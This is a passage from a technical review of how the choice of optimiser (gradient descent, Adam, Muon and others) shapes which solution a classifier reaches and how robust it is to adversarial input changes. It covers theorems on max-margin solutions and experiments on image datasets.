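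A penalty on the weights can replace the optimiser's bias. Faghri and colleagues show that if the training objective penalises some norm of the weights, the direction of its minimiser approaches that of the max-margin solution in that norm as the penalty's strength shrinks towards zero. A tiny l1 penalty therefore leads to the classifier that best resists l-infinity changes, whichever optimiser is used.

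The architecture also matters. A two-layer linear convolutional network can represent the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but gradient descent on its separate layers favours a different solution, one that keeps the l1 norm of the weights' Fourier coefficients small. These coefficients describe the weights as a sum of waves. The resulting classifier best resists attacks that limit the largest Fourier coefficient of the change. Faghri and colleagues built such an attack and tried it on deep networks for CIFAR-10, including adversarially trained ones. At a size of 20/255, which still looks small to a person, it reduced the accuracy of every network they tested to almost zero. The linear theory gives no guarantees for deep networks, but the attack shows that resistance to changes in one norm need not carry over to another.

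They also suggest that gradient descent is biased away from the true solution in the two-spheres experiment. The evidence for this is weak, since Gilmer and colleagues trained with Adam, and their quadratic network reached a perfect solution when it had enough data.

### One useful feature among many

In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) built a regression problem in which adaptive methods and gradient descent fit the same data but predict differently on new examples. They were interested in ordinary accuracy, but Khoury later used the problem to study robustness.

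Each example has a label of 1 or −1, and positive labels are more common. A linear model has to output the label, and it minimises the squared error. The inputs have three kinds of feature:

- Feature 1 is equal to the label.
- Features 2 and 3 are always 1.
- Every example has its own block of five private features, which are zero in all other examples. A positive example has a 1 in one of them and zeros in the rest, while a negative example has a 1 in all five.

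Feature 1 is enough to classify every example, including new ones. The private features look informative during training because each occurs with only one label, but they never occur in new examples. Wilson and colleagues compare them to the many rare features in real data. Six coordinates per training example are enough to build the problem.

Suppose there are 101 positive training examples and 100 negative ones, and all the weights start at zero. The initial force on each weight is the sum, over all examples, of the feature times the label. This sum is 201 for feature 1, and 1 for each of the two constant features. For a private feature, it is 1 if the feature belongs to a positive example and −1 if it belongs to a negative one.

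Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to these sums. If the weight on feature 1 is 201s and every other weight is s or −s, a positive example has the output 201s + 2s + s = 204s, and a negative example has −201s + 2s − 5s = −204s. Every example is then equally far from its target, so the next gradient has the same proportions as the first. Training stops at s = 1/204, with a weight of 0.985 on feature 1 and weights of about ±0.005 on the others.

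Adaptive methods divide each weight's gradient by a measure of its own past size, so feature 1 loses its advantage of 201 to 1. After the first step, all the weights have the same size s. A positive example has the output s + 2s + s = 4s and a negative one has −s + 2s − 5s = −4s. Every example is again equally far from its target, so the weights stay equal in size until s reaches 1/4. The model then fits all 201 examples exactly, but it gives each private feature as much weight as the label.

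Wilson and colleagues prove this for Adagrad, RMSProp and Adam. Their proof requires weights of equal size, with the signs of the initial sums, to give every training example an output in the same proportion to its target. This condition fails here if the two classes have exactly the same number of examples, because the sums for the constant features are then zero. The proof also omits ε, the small constant that these methods add to prevent division by zero. This omission should matter little in regression, since the gradients fall to the size of ε only when the model fits the targets almost perfectly.

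For other class sizes, gradient descent from zero still reaches the exact fit with the smallest l2 norm. Khoury corrected two errors in Wilson and colleagues' calculation of this fit. The corrected fit classifies every new example correctly if the training data include at least one example of each class.

### How much change each solution withstands

Khoury calculated the l2 and l-infinity radii of both solutions on new examples that they classify correctly. The table gives these radii for a training set of 101 positive and 100 negative examples, along with the l1 radii, which can be calculated from the same weights.

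| Solution and new example | l-infinity radius | l2 radius | l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, positive | 0.005 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Gradient descent, positive | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Gradient descent, negative | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Feature 1 only, either class | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the adaptive solution, a new positive example has a score of three times the common weight size, and 604 weights are nonzero. The l2 radius is therefore 3/√604, or 0.12, and the l-infinity radius is 3/604. (Khoury's printed l2 formula gives 0.13, because its derivation counts each of a negative example's five private features with a weight of 5 instead of 1. The trend is the same.)

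Each new training example adds one or five nonzero weights to the adaptive solution, all of the same size, but the score of a new positive example stays at three times that size. The l2 and l-infinity radii therefore both tend to zero as the training set grows. With 10,000 examples per class, they are about 0.012 and 0.00005.

The gradient descent solution also has a nonzero weight for every private feature, but these weights shrink as their number grows. Their absolute values add up to about 3 however many examples there are, and the weight on feature 1 is close to 1. The l1 norm therefore approaches 4, and the l-infinity radius approaches 1/4. The squares of the small weights add up to nearly 0, so the l2 radius approaches 1.

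In this problem, the training data fill the extra dimensions, and the optimiser determines how much weight they get. Empty coordinates would not hurt either solution, because their weights would stay at zero.

### A classifier that fails before any attack

On a new negative example, the adaptive solution outputs −1/4 + 2/4 = 1/4, so it wrongly labels the example positive. It classified the negative training examples correctly only because of their private features, and a new example's private features have zero weight. The adaptive solution thus labels every new example positive. A classifier that always answers "positive" would be just as accurate, and no attack could change its answer. This weakens the problem as an example of adversarial vulnerability, because the main failure is in ordinary accuracy.

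A simpler version of the problem avoids this difficulty. It has no constant features, and every example, positive or negative, has a single private feature with the value 1. Adaptive methods again give all the weights the same size, 1/2, but now a new example has an output of 1/2 or −1/2, with the correct sign. With n training examples, this classifier has an l2 radius of 1/√(n + 1) and an l-infinity radius of 1/(n + 1). For n = 200, these are 0.07 and 0.005. Gradient descent from zero gives a classifier that is just as accurate, but its l2 radius is almost 1 and its l-infinity radius is 1/2. So the difference in robustness does not depend on the failure in accuracy.

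The adaptive solution's weights have the smallest l-infinity norm of any exact fit, because a positive example has only four nonzero features, all equal to 1, so at least one weight must be 1/4 or more. Khoury writes that one might have expected this small norm to protect against l-infinity attacks, but it protects against l1 attacks instead. An l1 attacker needs a change of 3 to fool the adaptive solution on a positive example, compared with 1.01 for gradient descent. The adaptive solution is fragile only against the two kinds of attack that Khoury considered.

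Neither kind of optimiser finds the solution that uses only feature 1. That solution is outside the span of the training inputs, so gradient descent can't reach it from zero, however much data it has. Khoury shows that l2 adversarial training doesn't reach it either. Greedy coordinate descent would reach it, because the sum for feature 1 is the largest at the start and stays the largest until the fit is exact, since changing that feature's weight shrinks every example's error in the same proportion. This agrees with the rule for linear classifiers, since the one-feature solution has the smallest l1 norm of all exact fits.

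The same solution also shows why a guarantee for training examples may not hold for new ones. On the training examples, gradient descent's solution has an l2 radius of 1.007, slightly larger than the one-feature solution's radius of 1. The increase comes from the private features, which don't help with new examples, and on new negative examples the radius drops to 0.98.

Giving each misleading feature its own coordinate makes the problem artificial in an important way. Separate coordinates are plausible for data such as word counts, where a rare word may occur in a single document, but less so for pixels. As with the tilted circles, rotating the inputs to spread every feature over many coordinates would leave gradient descent's l2 radius unchanged, but the adaptive methods could reach a quite different solution.

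### Adam and its small constant

Sign descent only approximates Adam, and the difference can matter in classification. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, plus a small constant ε. While the gradients are much larger than ε, the steps are close to those of sign descent. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the divisor is almost the same for every weight, so the steps become roughly proportional to the gradient. A classifier trained on separable data eventually reaches this point because its gradients shrink as its loss falls towards zero.

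Earlier work had proved that Adam maximises the margin for the l-infinity norm of the weights if ε is zero, and the l2 margin if ε is positive. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, analysed what happens between these two extremes. They consider Adam with all the training data in every batch and with step sizes that shrink like 1/t^a, where t is the number of steps and a is between 1/3 and 1. If a is below 1, the steps begin to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps on the order of

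(log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)).

At that point, the classifier itself is still close to the l-infinity max-margin solution. If the l-infinity and l2 solutions differ, the number of steps needed to get reasonably close to the l2 solution grows like a power of 1/ε.

The delay occurs because the weights have already grown to a size of about log(1/ε) when the steps change. To turn such a long vector noticeably, the weights must move a similar distance. But the steps are now those of gradient descent on a tiny loss, and the distance they cover grows only logarithmically with the accumulated step size.

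For PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁸, log(1/ε) is about 18. If the step sizes shrink like 1/√t, the second phase begins after roughly 18² steps, or a few hundred, multiplied by a constant that depends on the data. The classifier approaches the l2 solution only after on the order of 10⁸ steps raised to some constant power, which Fan and Szepesvári do not determine. If the step sizes shrink like 1/t, the length of the second phase grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. In practice, a linear classifier trained with full-batch Adam may well stay near the solution that suits l1 attacks, even though the theory for endless training predicts the one that suits l2 attacks.

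Batch size also affects which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that Adam with one example per batch can converge to the l2 max-margin solution on some datasets. To see how this might happen, suppose every input coordinate is 1 or −1. The gradient from a single example then has the same size for every weight, so Adam rescales all the weights' gradients equally and its steps follow the gradient. A full-batch gradient averages over examples that partly cancel, so some weights have larger gradients than others, and Adam evens these out. On other datasets, Adam with single examples maximises a margin in a norm that depends on the data. Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of the gradient, reaches the l-infinity solution at any batch size.

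### Muon in theory and in practice

Muon, a popular optimiser for training large language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Idealised Muon keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. Without Muon's running average of gradients, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

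*Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) showed that idealised Muon maximises the margin for the spectral norm of the weights. The rule of Faghri and colleagues holds for any norm, so we can use it to find the matching attack norm. For matrix inputs and two classes, this is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the change to the input.

In practice, Muon approximates this operation. It divides the gradient by its length plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that these approximations change the eventual solution. With a fixed number of polynomial steps and a positive constant, Muon converges on separable data to the same l2 max-margin solution as gradient descent.

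The cause is similar to Adam's. Once the gradient's norm is much smaller than the constant, dividing the gradient by their sum gives a matrix with very small singular values. The polynomial is almost linear near zero, so five rounds multiply all these values by nearly the same number, about 485. The step is then almost a fixed multiple of the gradient. Wu and colleagues prove that the remaining differences add up to a finite amount, so Muon's weights stay within a bounded distance of those of gradient descent while both grow without limit.

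They illustrate the difference with a single positive example, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent learns diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and idealised Muon learns equal weights. If each solution gives the example a score of 1, the l2 radii are 2.24 for gradient descent and 2.12 for idealised Muon, and the nuclear-norm radii are 2.5 and 3 respectively. If the constant is removed but the number of rounds stays fixed, Muon can reach a third solution. One round of a simpler, cubic polynomial gives weights in the ratio 1.57 to 1, which maximise neither margin. Muon with the cubic polynomial recovers the spectral solution if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the training time.

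For ordinary inputs and several classes, the spectral norm still gives some protection against l2 attacks. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an l2 change of size ε to the input moves the difference between two class scores by at most √2·ε times the product of the layers' spectral norms. This is only an upper bound, so the solution with the largest spectral margin need not be the most robust. The theorem about practical Muon also describes training that never ends. Fan and Szepesvári's argument about turning a long weight vector suggests that Muon's classifier, like Adam's, could take far longer to change direction than Muon's steps do.

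## Clustered data, where gradient descent passes over a robust network

Among linear classifiers, the max-margin solution in the l2 norm also protects the training examples best against l2 attacks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this does not always hold for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. On some data, training leads to a network that small input changes can fool, even though another network of the same kind fits the data and withstands much larger changes.

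In their networks, hidden unit j has weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ (a constant added to its weighted sum) and an output weight vⱼ. The network computes

N(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

and predicts the class from the sign. Training adjusts all of these numbers by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exponential or logistic loss.

### Random inputs are nearly at right angles

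The theorem requires inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal, meaning almost at right angles to one another. Random points in a high-dimensional space have this property because most of a sphere lies near its equator. If we take one random point on a sphere of radius 1 as the north pole, another point's height above the equator is the cosine of the angle between them, which is usually only about 1/√d. In 3,072 dimensions it is typically 0.018, so the angle is within about a degree of a right angle. Even among 50,000 random points, the largest cosine between any two would be about 0.11.

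### Three networks that fit the same data

Vardi and colleagues illustrate their result with d inputs, one along each coordinate axis. Half are labelled 1 and half −1. For d = 3,072, each input has length 55.4.

A robust network for these data has one hidden unit per example. Unit j has weights 2xⱼ/d, a bias of −1 and the example's label as its output weight. The weighted sum plus the bias is 2 − 1 = 1 on the unit's own example and −1 on every other example, where the unit is off. An attacker has to move an input by 27.7, half its length, to bring the output to zero.

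If we halve all the weights and remove the biases, the network still fits every example, but all the other units are on the verge of switching on. An attacker can then move a positive example slightly towards all 1,536 negative examples at once and slightly back along its own axis. The output reaches zero after a total movement of 1.41.

A third network needs only two units. One unit's weights are the sum of the positive inputs divided by d, and the other's are the sum of the negative inputs divided by d. This network is the most fragile of the three, with an l2 radius of 1.

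The table compares the l2 radii with the sum of the squares of all weights and biases. (Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number doesn't change the network's output, so the table uses the scaling with the smallest sum.)

| Network | Sum of squares | l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with biases | 6,148 | 27.7 |
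| One unit per example, no biases | 111 | 1.41 |
| One unit per class, no biases | 2.8 | 1 |

The robust network has a large sum because of its biases. It keeps a unit off on the other 3,071 examples with a bias about 28 times as large as the unit's weight vector. A training method that favours small weights and biases therefore favours the fragile networks.

Robust networks also exist for inputs that are only nearly orthogonal. If no cosine between two inputs exceeds c, Vardi and colleagues' construction, which again uses one unit per example, withstands input changes of up to (1 − c)·√d/4. For 50,000 random points in 3,072 dimensions, that is about 12.

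### What the max-margin conditions imply

The proof that training does not find these robust networks starts from a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky. Once gradient flow classifies every training example correctly with a low enough loss, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of a constrained minimisation problem. The problem is to minimise the sum of the squares of all weights and biases while giving every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, but it may not be even a local minimum.

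The KKT conditions give every training example i a multiplier λᵢ that is zero or positive. It can be positive only if the example's output is exactly 1 on the correct side. The weights of each hidden unit are then

wⱼ = vⱼ · Σ λᵢ·yᵢ·xᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label and the sum runs over the examples that switch the unit on. The bias is the same sum without the xᵢ. (An example exactly at the unit's threshold may count in part.)

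Vardi and colleagues first show that the network's output on every training example is exactly 1 or −1. If an example had an output of larger magnitude, its multiplier would be zero, and its output could come only from its small inner products with the other examples. For these to add up to more than 1 in magnitude, another example would need a very large multiplier. That example's own output would then also exceed 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for an example with a positive multiplier.

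The attack uses a perturbation z, a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ (the sum of all positive inputs minus the sum of all negative ones). In the inner product of z with a unit's weights, each label appears twice and cancels, so all the large terms have the sign of the unit's output weight. Near-orthogonality keeps the remaining terms too small to change the sign of the inner product. Subtracting z from a positive example therefore lowers the input to every unit with a positive output weight and raises the input to every unit with a negative one.

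Some of the negative units may be off at the original example, so raising their inputs has no effect at first. However, the KKT conditions also imply that these inputs are no more than slightly below zero. Subtracting part of z brings them to their thresholds, and subtracting the rest lowers the network's output from 1 to −1 or below. For negative examples, the attacker adds z instead.

For m examples, the vector Σ yᵢxᵢ has length about √(md). The attack needs a perturbation z equal to this vector scaled by a factor on the order of 1/m. If each class makes up a fixed share of the examples, the length of z is therefore on the order of √(d/m), or 1/√m of the input's length.

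The same z works for every training example and for every network that satisfies the conditions, regardless of its width or starting weights, so an attacker who has the training data does not need to see the network. Because z lies in the span of the training inputs, the fragility does not come from the starting weights that training leaves unchanged, which Melamed and colleagues studied. Weight decay shrinks those weights, but it is unlikely to help here because a preference for small weights leads to the fragile network.

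### How many examples the theorem allows

If p is the largest inner product between two training inputs, ignoring signs, the theorem allows at most

m = (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

examples. For exactly orthogonal inputs in 3,072 dimensions, this is 1,024. For random inputs p is a few times √d, which lowers the limit to about 8. In a million dimensions it is still only about 90. An extension of the theorem limits only the number of examples that have the smallest margin, so the training set itself may be larger, but it guarantees adversarial examples only for that subset.

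Vardi and colleagues tested larger training sets in experiments. They drew random points in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000, gave them random labels and trained networks on up to d^1.5 of them, or about 32,000 for d = 1,000. In every case, a single change far shorter than √d flipped the network's classification of all the examples whose margin was within 10% of the smallest. These examples made up at least 92% of the training set. With d training examples, varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

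A network trained on random labels can't learn anything that generalises beyond the training set, so these experiments can't show whether an accurate classifier would also be fragile. The theorem doesn't settle this either, because it covers only attacks on training examples.

### Accurate on new examples, and still fragile

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) closed this gap by modelling the data as k clusters. Each cluster has a single label and a centre of length √d, and its points scatter around the centre with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. Only the centres have to be nearly orthogonal, so the training set can be much larger than d.

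Their assumption is

k · (p + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10,

where p is the largest inner product between two centres, again ignoring signs. The training set needs at least k·(ln d)² examples, which makes it very likely to include every cluster. It also must not be astronomically large, because a vast sample would contain stray points from one class near the centre of another.

Under these conditions, every KKT point classifies nearly all new examples correctly. Yet if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a change to the input on the order of √(d/k) flips nearly all of those predictions. The change is along the sum of the positive cluster centres minus the sum of the negative ones.

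The trained network is accurate and fragile for the same reason. Together, the units with positive output weights have a large component towards every positive cluster, so a new example from any of these clusters produces a clear positive output. The same components make the network sensitive to changes in the directions of all k clusters at once. A robust network with one unit per cluster avoids this sensitivity because a typical example activates only one unit. Frei and colleagues construct such a network, with weights 4μ/d and a bias of −2 for each cluster centre μ, and prove that it withstands changes of up to √d/8.

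Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and 26 clusters, half of them positive, with exactly orthogonal centres of length 100. Let σ be 0.01, so that a typical example lies about 1 from its centre. With these values, 26 is the largest number of clusters the assumption allows. A training set of 2,206 examples is large enough for the theorem to apply, and the limiting network's error rate on new examples is then below one in a hundred trillion.

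The theorem gives only the order of magnitude of the attack. A linear classifier that Frei and colleagues offer as a comparison provides a concrete figure. Its weight vector is the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, divided by d. The classifier gives each centre a score of 1 or −1, and its weight vector has length √(k/d), so its l2 radius is √(d/k). The table shows approximate radii for this example and for a larger one with σ = 0.001.

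| | 10,000 dimensions, 26 clusters | 1,000,000 dimensions, 1,776 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an input | 100 | 1,000 |
| Nearest neighbour, radius | 71 | 707 |
| Robust network, radius | 50 | 500 |
| Linear comparison, radius | 20 | 24 |

The linear classifier's radius is 1/√k times the input's length, regardless of dimension. Dimension matters because it limits how many clusters can be nearly orthogonal. A high-dimensional space can hold many such clusters, and gradient flow then finds a network that an attacker can fool by combining them.

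A nearest-neighbour classifier learns this task robustly from the same training set, so the task belongs to World 5, where only the right algorithm may be missing. A network with at least one unit per cluster can also represent a robust solution. But when there are many clusters, gradient flow doesn't reach any robust solution, even in a wider network.

The explicit assumption is very restrictive for wide clusters. If σ is 1, it rules out even two clusters in a million dimensions and allows only four in ten million. It also ensures that a linear classifier can separate nearly all the data. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, including cases where no linear classifier works.

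### Averages and individual centres

The KKT argument shows that the trained network is sensitive to every cluster, but it doesn't show what the individual units learn. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent on clustered data makes each hidden unit's weights an average of the cluster centres. They confirmed this averaging in experiments on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and argue that it is a main cause of fragility in deep networks. The proof supports this explanation for clustered data, but not for deep networks in general.

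In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) change the activation function to prevent averaging. They raise the ReLU's output to a power p and divide the result by the length of the unit's weight vector raised to the power p − 1. For p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For larger p, a unit responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

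They compare two classifiers on data with K orthogonal cluster centres of length 1. The first has a unit for the average direction of each class, and its l2 radius is about 1/√K. The second has a unit for each centre and a power of at least 2, and its radius is about 0.71, half the distance between two centres. With 26 clusters, the first classifier's radius is 0.196. For centres of length 100 this becomes 19.6, which matches the 20 in the table.

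Raising each ReLU's output to a power protects against changes spread over many directions. If an attacker makes a change of length 0.3, divided equally among the 13 opposing centres, the input to each of their units rises by 0.083. With ordinary ReLUs, the total response is 13 × 0.083 = 1.08, enough to outweigh the correct unit's output of 1. Squaring each response first gives a total of only 0.09, and cubing gives 0.0075. Ordinary ReLUs therefore need biases as well as units pointed at individual centres, as the coordinate-axis example showed.

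Min and Vidal proved these radii for classifiers they constructed themselves. They conjecture that gradient flow reaches these classifiers, assuming a wide network, small clusters, plenty of data, tiny starting weights and, for the robust classifier, a power of at least 3. With tiny starting weights, the units first turn towards particular directions and grow only later. An ordinary ReLU unit turns towards an equally weighted sum of the examples that switch it on, which leads to the class average. With a power of 3, each example's pull is also multiplied by the square of the cosine of its angle to the unit. The nearest centre then pulls hardest, and the unit tends to settle there. Their partial proof covers this early phase for a training set consisting of the exact centres.

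In a simulation with 1,000 dimensions, 10 clusters and 2,000 hidden units, SGD produced the predicted networks. With ordinary ReLUs, the units that mattered pointed in the two average directions, whereas with ReLUs raised to the power of 3 they covered all ten cluster centres. The network with cubed ReLUs was much more robust.

Min and Vidal then trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones on MNIST, where each digit is a natural cluster. They first subtracted the average image, after which images of the same digit tended to point in similar directions and images of different digits did not. Higher powers improved robustness to l-infinity attacks and slightly raised ordinary accuracy. But the units did not learn individual digits, and the training used Adam and ordinary starting weights, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. They found similar gains on ordinary ten-digit classification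 and on Caltech256 photographs, using features from a pretrained network.

Another remedy is more detailed supervision, which Li and colleagues report can improve robustness. A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose the labels name the cluster as well as the class, and a classifier scores each cluster by the inner product of its centre with the input, then reports the class of the highest-scoring cluster. Small increases in many wrong scores no longer add up, so an attacker has to raise one wrong score above the right one. For orthogonal centres of length 1, this takes a change of 0.71 however many clusters there are.

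### Training that never ends

All the KKT results describe a limit that training approaches but never reaches. Melamed and colleagues list training time among the restrictions of Vardi and colleagues' theorem, along with its limits on the number of examples and their correlations. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, and had to keep increasing the learning rate to get there.

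Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, measured how fast gradient descent converges in a case where the limit is robust. Their data consist of two numbers, −1 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one. The network has two hidden units with fixed output weights of 1 and −1. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both examples.

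Gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size does approach this boundary, once it has classified both examples correctly. But for almost all starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. The boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator settles at a value that depends on the starting weights and biases, while the denominator grows like ln t.

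For example, if the weights start at 3 and −1 with no biases, the boundary starts at 0. With a step size of 0.05, the update rules move it to about 0.14 after a thousand steps. It then moves back toward 0, reaching 0.078 after a million steps and 0.051 after a billion, and would need roughly 10⁴⁴ steps to get within 0.01 of the best position.

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with standard random starting weights. The network classified both examples correctly in 2,368 of them, and in each of these the numerator settled near its predicted value. The numerator was at least 1 in about a tenth of these 2,368 runs, where getting within 0.01 of the best boundary would therefore require a denominator of about 100.

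They conclude that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster. Slow convergence has only a modest practical effect in this small example, though, since the classifier has 86% of the best possible radius after a thousand steps. They also credit Min and Vidal (2025) with proving that gradient flow can find robust classifiers on clustered data when the network uses the power activation, but note that this proof doesn't bound the training time.

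Slow convergence is also a problem for the theorems about fragile limits, because a network whose training stops early may still be far from the solution they describe. Min and Vidal's early-phase analysis suggests that averaging can begin long before the limit if the starting weights are tiny. For ordinary starting weights, the KKT theorems do not establish when the fragility appears. They also cover only networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient flow. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether deeper networks behave the same way and whether another optimiser would favour robust networks.

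## Image classifiers trained with SGD, Adam and RMSProp

The theorems about which solution an optimiser reaches cover linear models and networks with one hidden layer, so experiments are needed to find out whether the choice of optimiser matters for deeper image classifiers. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained networks with SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets and compared their robustness to changes in the test images. They used ordinary training, without adversarial examples.

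### Similar accuracy, different robustness

Besides MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues used CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers), Caltech101 (objects) and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and an 18-layer one on the rest. For each optimiser they tried many learning rates (step sizes) and kept the network with the best accuracy on unaltered validation images, so robustness did not affect the choice. They switched off weight decay and batch normalisation, and averaged each result over three training runs.

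They then altered the test images with Gaussian noise, l2 attacks and l-infinity attacks. The attacks, from Croce and Hein, combine several methods so that one can succeed where another fails. The table gives each network's test accuracy, in percent, on three of the collections.

| Collection and change | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| MNIST, noise of variance 0.1 | 95.6 | 89.3 | 90.6 |
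| MNIST, l2 attack of 1.0 | 66.3 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| MNIST, l-infinity attack of 0.1 | 31.5 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, noise of variance 0.007 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 attack of 0.2 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity attack of 2/255 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Imagenette, unaltered | 89.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Imagenette, noise of variance 0.05 | 67.2 | 29.1 | 28.3 |
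| Imagenette, l2 attack of 1.0 | 44.1 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Imagenette, l-infinity attack of 2/255 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Accuracy on unaltered images usually differed by less than 1 point between optimisers, and the largest difference was about 3 points, on Caltech101. Under attack, the SGD networks did best in 41 of 42 comparisons (seven datasets, two norms and three distances). The exception was the weakest l2 attack on CIFAR-100, where RMSProp led by less than half a point. Under noise, SGD led in 18 of 21 comparisons, and the exceptions were all at the lowest noise level.

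The SGD networks were still fragile. The l2 attack reduced the accuracy of all three networks more than the CIFAR-10 noise in the table did, even though the noise has a typical l2 length of 4.6, 23 times that of the attack. With an l-infinity change of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell below 1% for every optimiser.

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison under other conditions. SGD with momentum, which keeps a running average of past gradients, gave similar results to plain SGD. Batch normalisation made all three networks less robust, as in the earlier experiment on two circles. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 distance of 0.2 fell to 27.9% for SGD, about 16% for Adam and about 15% for RMSProp. In a test on spoken commands, accuracy under an l2 change of 0.01 was 70% for SGD and about 60% for the other two.

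They also tested a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. They kept its pretrained layers fixed and trained only the final part with each of the three optimisers. An l-infinity change of 1/255 reduced accuracy from over 99% to about 1% in every case. SGD did slightly better, but all three networks had fixed layers trained with Adam, so this test provides little evidence about how the optimiser affects a whole transformer.

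### Frequencies that training can do without

Ma and colleagues explain the difference in terms of frequencies. Any image is a sum of cosine waves. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Most of the energy in photographs (the sum of the squared amplitudes) is at low frequencies.

To find out how much of this information a classifier needs, they trained networks on images with some of the waves removed and tested the networks on unaltered images. They removed either the waves with the smallest amplitudes or those with the highest frequencies. Accuracy stayed high even when they removed more than half of the waves.

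They conclude that a network must use certain frequencies correctly to fit its training data, but that the data hardly constrain how it uses the others. Two networks can therefore agree on ordinary images but respond very differently when an attacker adds energy at a frequency barely used in training.

They tested this by dividing the frequencies into ten bands with the same number of waves in each, then adding noise of equal strength to the test images in one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by similar amounts for all three optimisers. As the noise moved to higher bands, it soon stopped affecting the SGD networks, but the Adam and RMSProp networks remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, both were especially vulnerable to noise in the sixth to eighth bands.

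This pattern shows where the adaptive networks' extra sensitivity to noise lies, but not how it arises during training. Ma and colleagues used a linear model to study how it arises.

### A regression problem with one unused frequency

Each input in this problem consists of three numbers and is a combination of three waves with the shapes (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), each scaled to length 1. The data contain random amounts of the first two waves and none of the third. The correct weights on the first two are 5 and 10. The weight on the third doesn't affect the training error, so the most robust solution sets it to zero.

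Gradient descent never changes the third weight, because every gradient lies in the span of the training inputs. In Ma and colleagues' simulation this weight started at 0.02 and stayed there.

Sign descent, by contrast, can change the third weight. The gradient for the three inputs has the form (A + B, A, A − B), where A is proportional to the remaining error in the first wave's weight and B to the error in the second's. While A is larger than B in magnitude, all three components have the same sign, so each step is a multiple of (1, 1, 1) and leaves the third weight unchanged. Once B is larger, the outer two components have opposite signs and the middle one has the same sign as A. If A and B are both positive, for example, the signs are (1, 1, −1). The inner product of this vector with (1, −2, 1) is −2, so each step now changes the third weight too. The third weight keeps moving in one direction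 until the first wave's error reaches zero. After that, A keeps changing sign and the movements roughly cancel.

With the variances and step size that Ma and colleagues used, these rules take the third weight to about −4.3. The squared length of the weight vector is then about 144, compared with 125 for gradient descent. This agrees with the ratio of 1.146 that they measured in their simulation. Adam and RMSProp also ended with larger weights than gradient descent.

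Sign descent reaches the correct weights on the first two waves, to within a small oscillation, in about 820 steps. Gradient descent needs 40,000 steps to remove only 63% of the error in the second wave.

Robustness falls only slightly in this example, because the l2 change needed to move the output by a given amount shrinks by 7%. Ma and colleagues write that gradient descent is always the more robust of the two in their model, but they assume the weights start near zero. If the third weight started far from zero, sign steps could also move it towards zero, as they did with the leftover weights in one of the earlier two-weight examples.

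### Nearly empty directions in photographs

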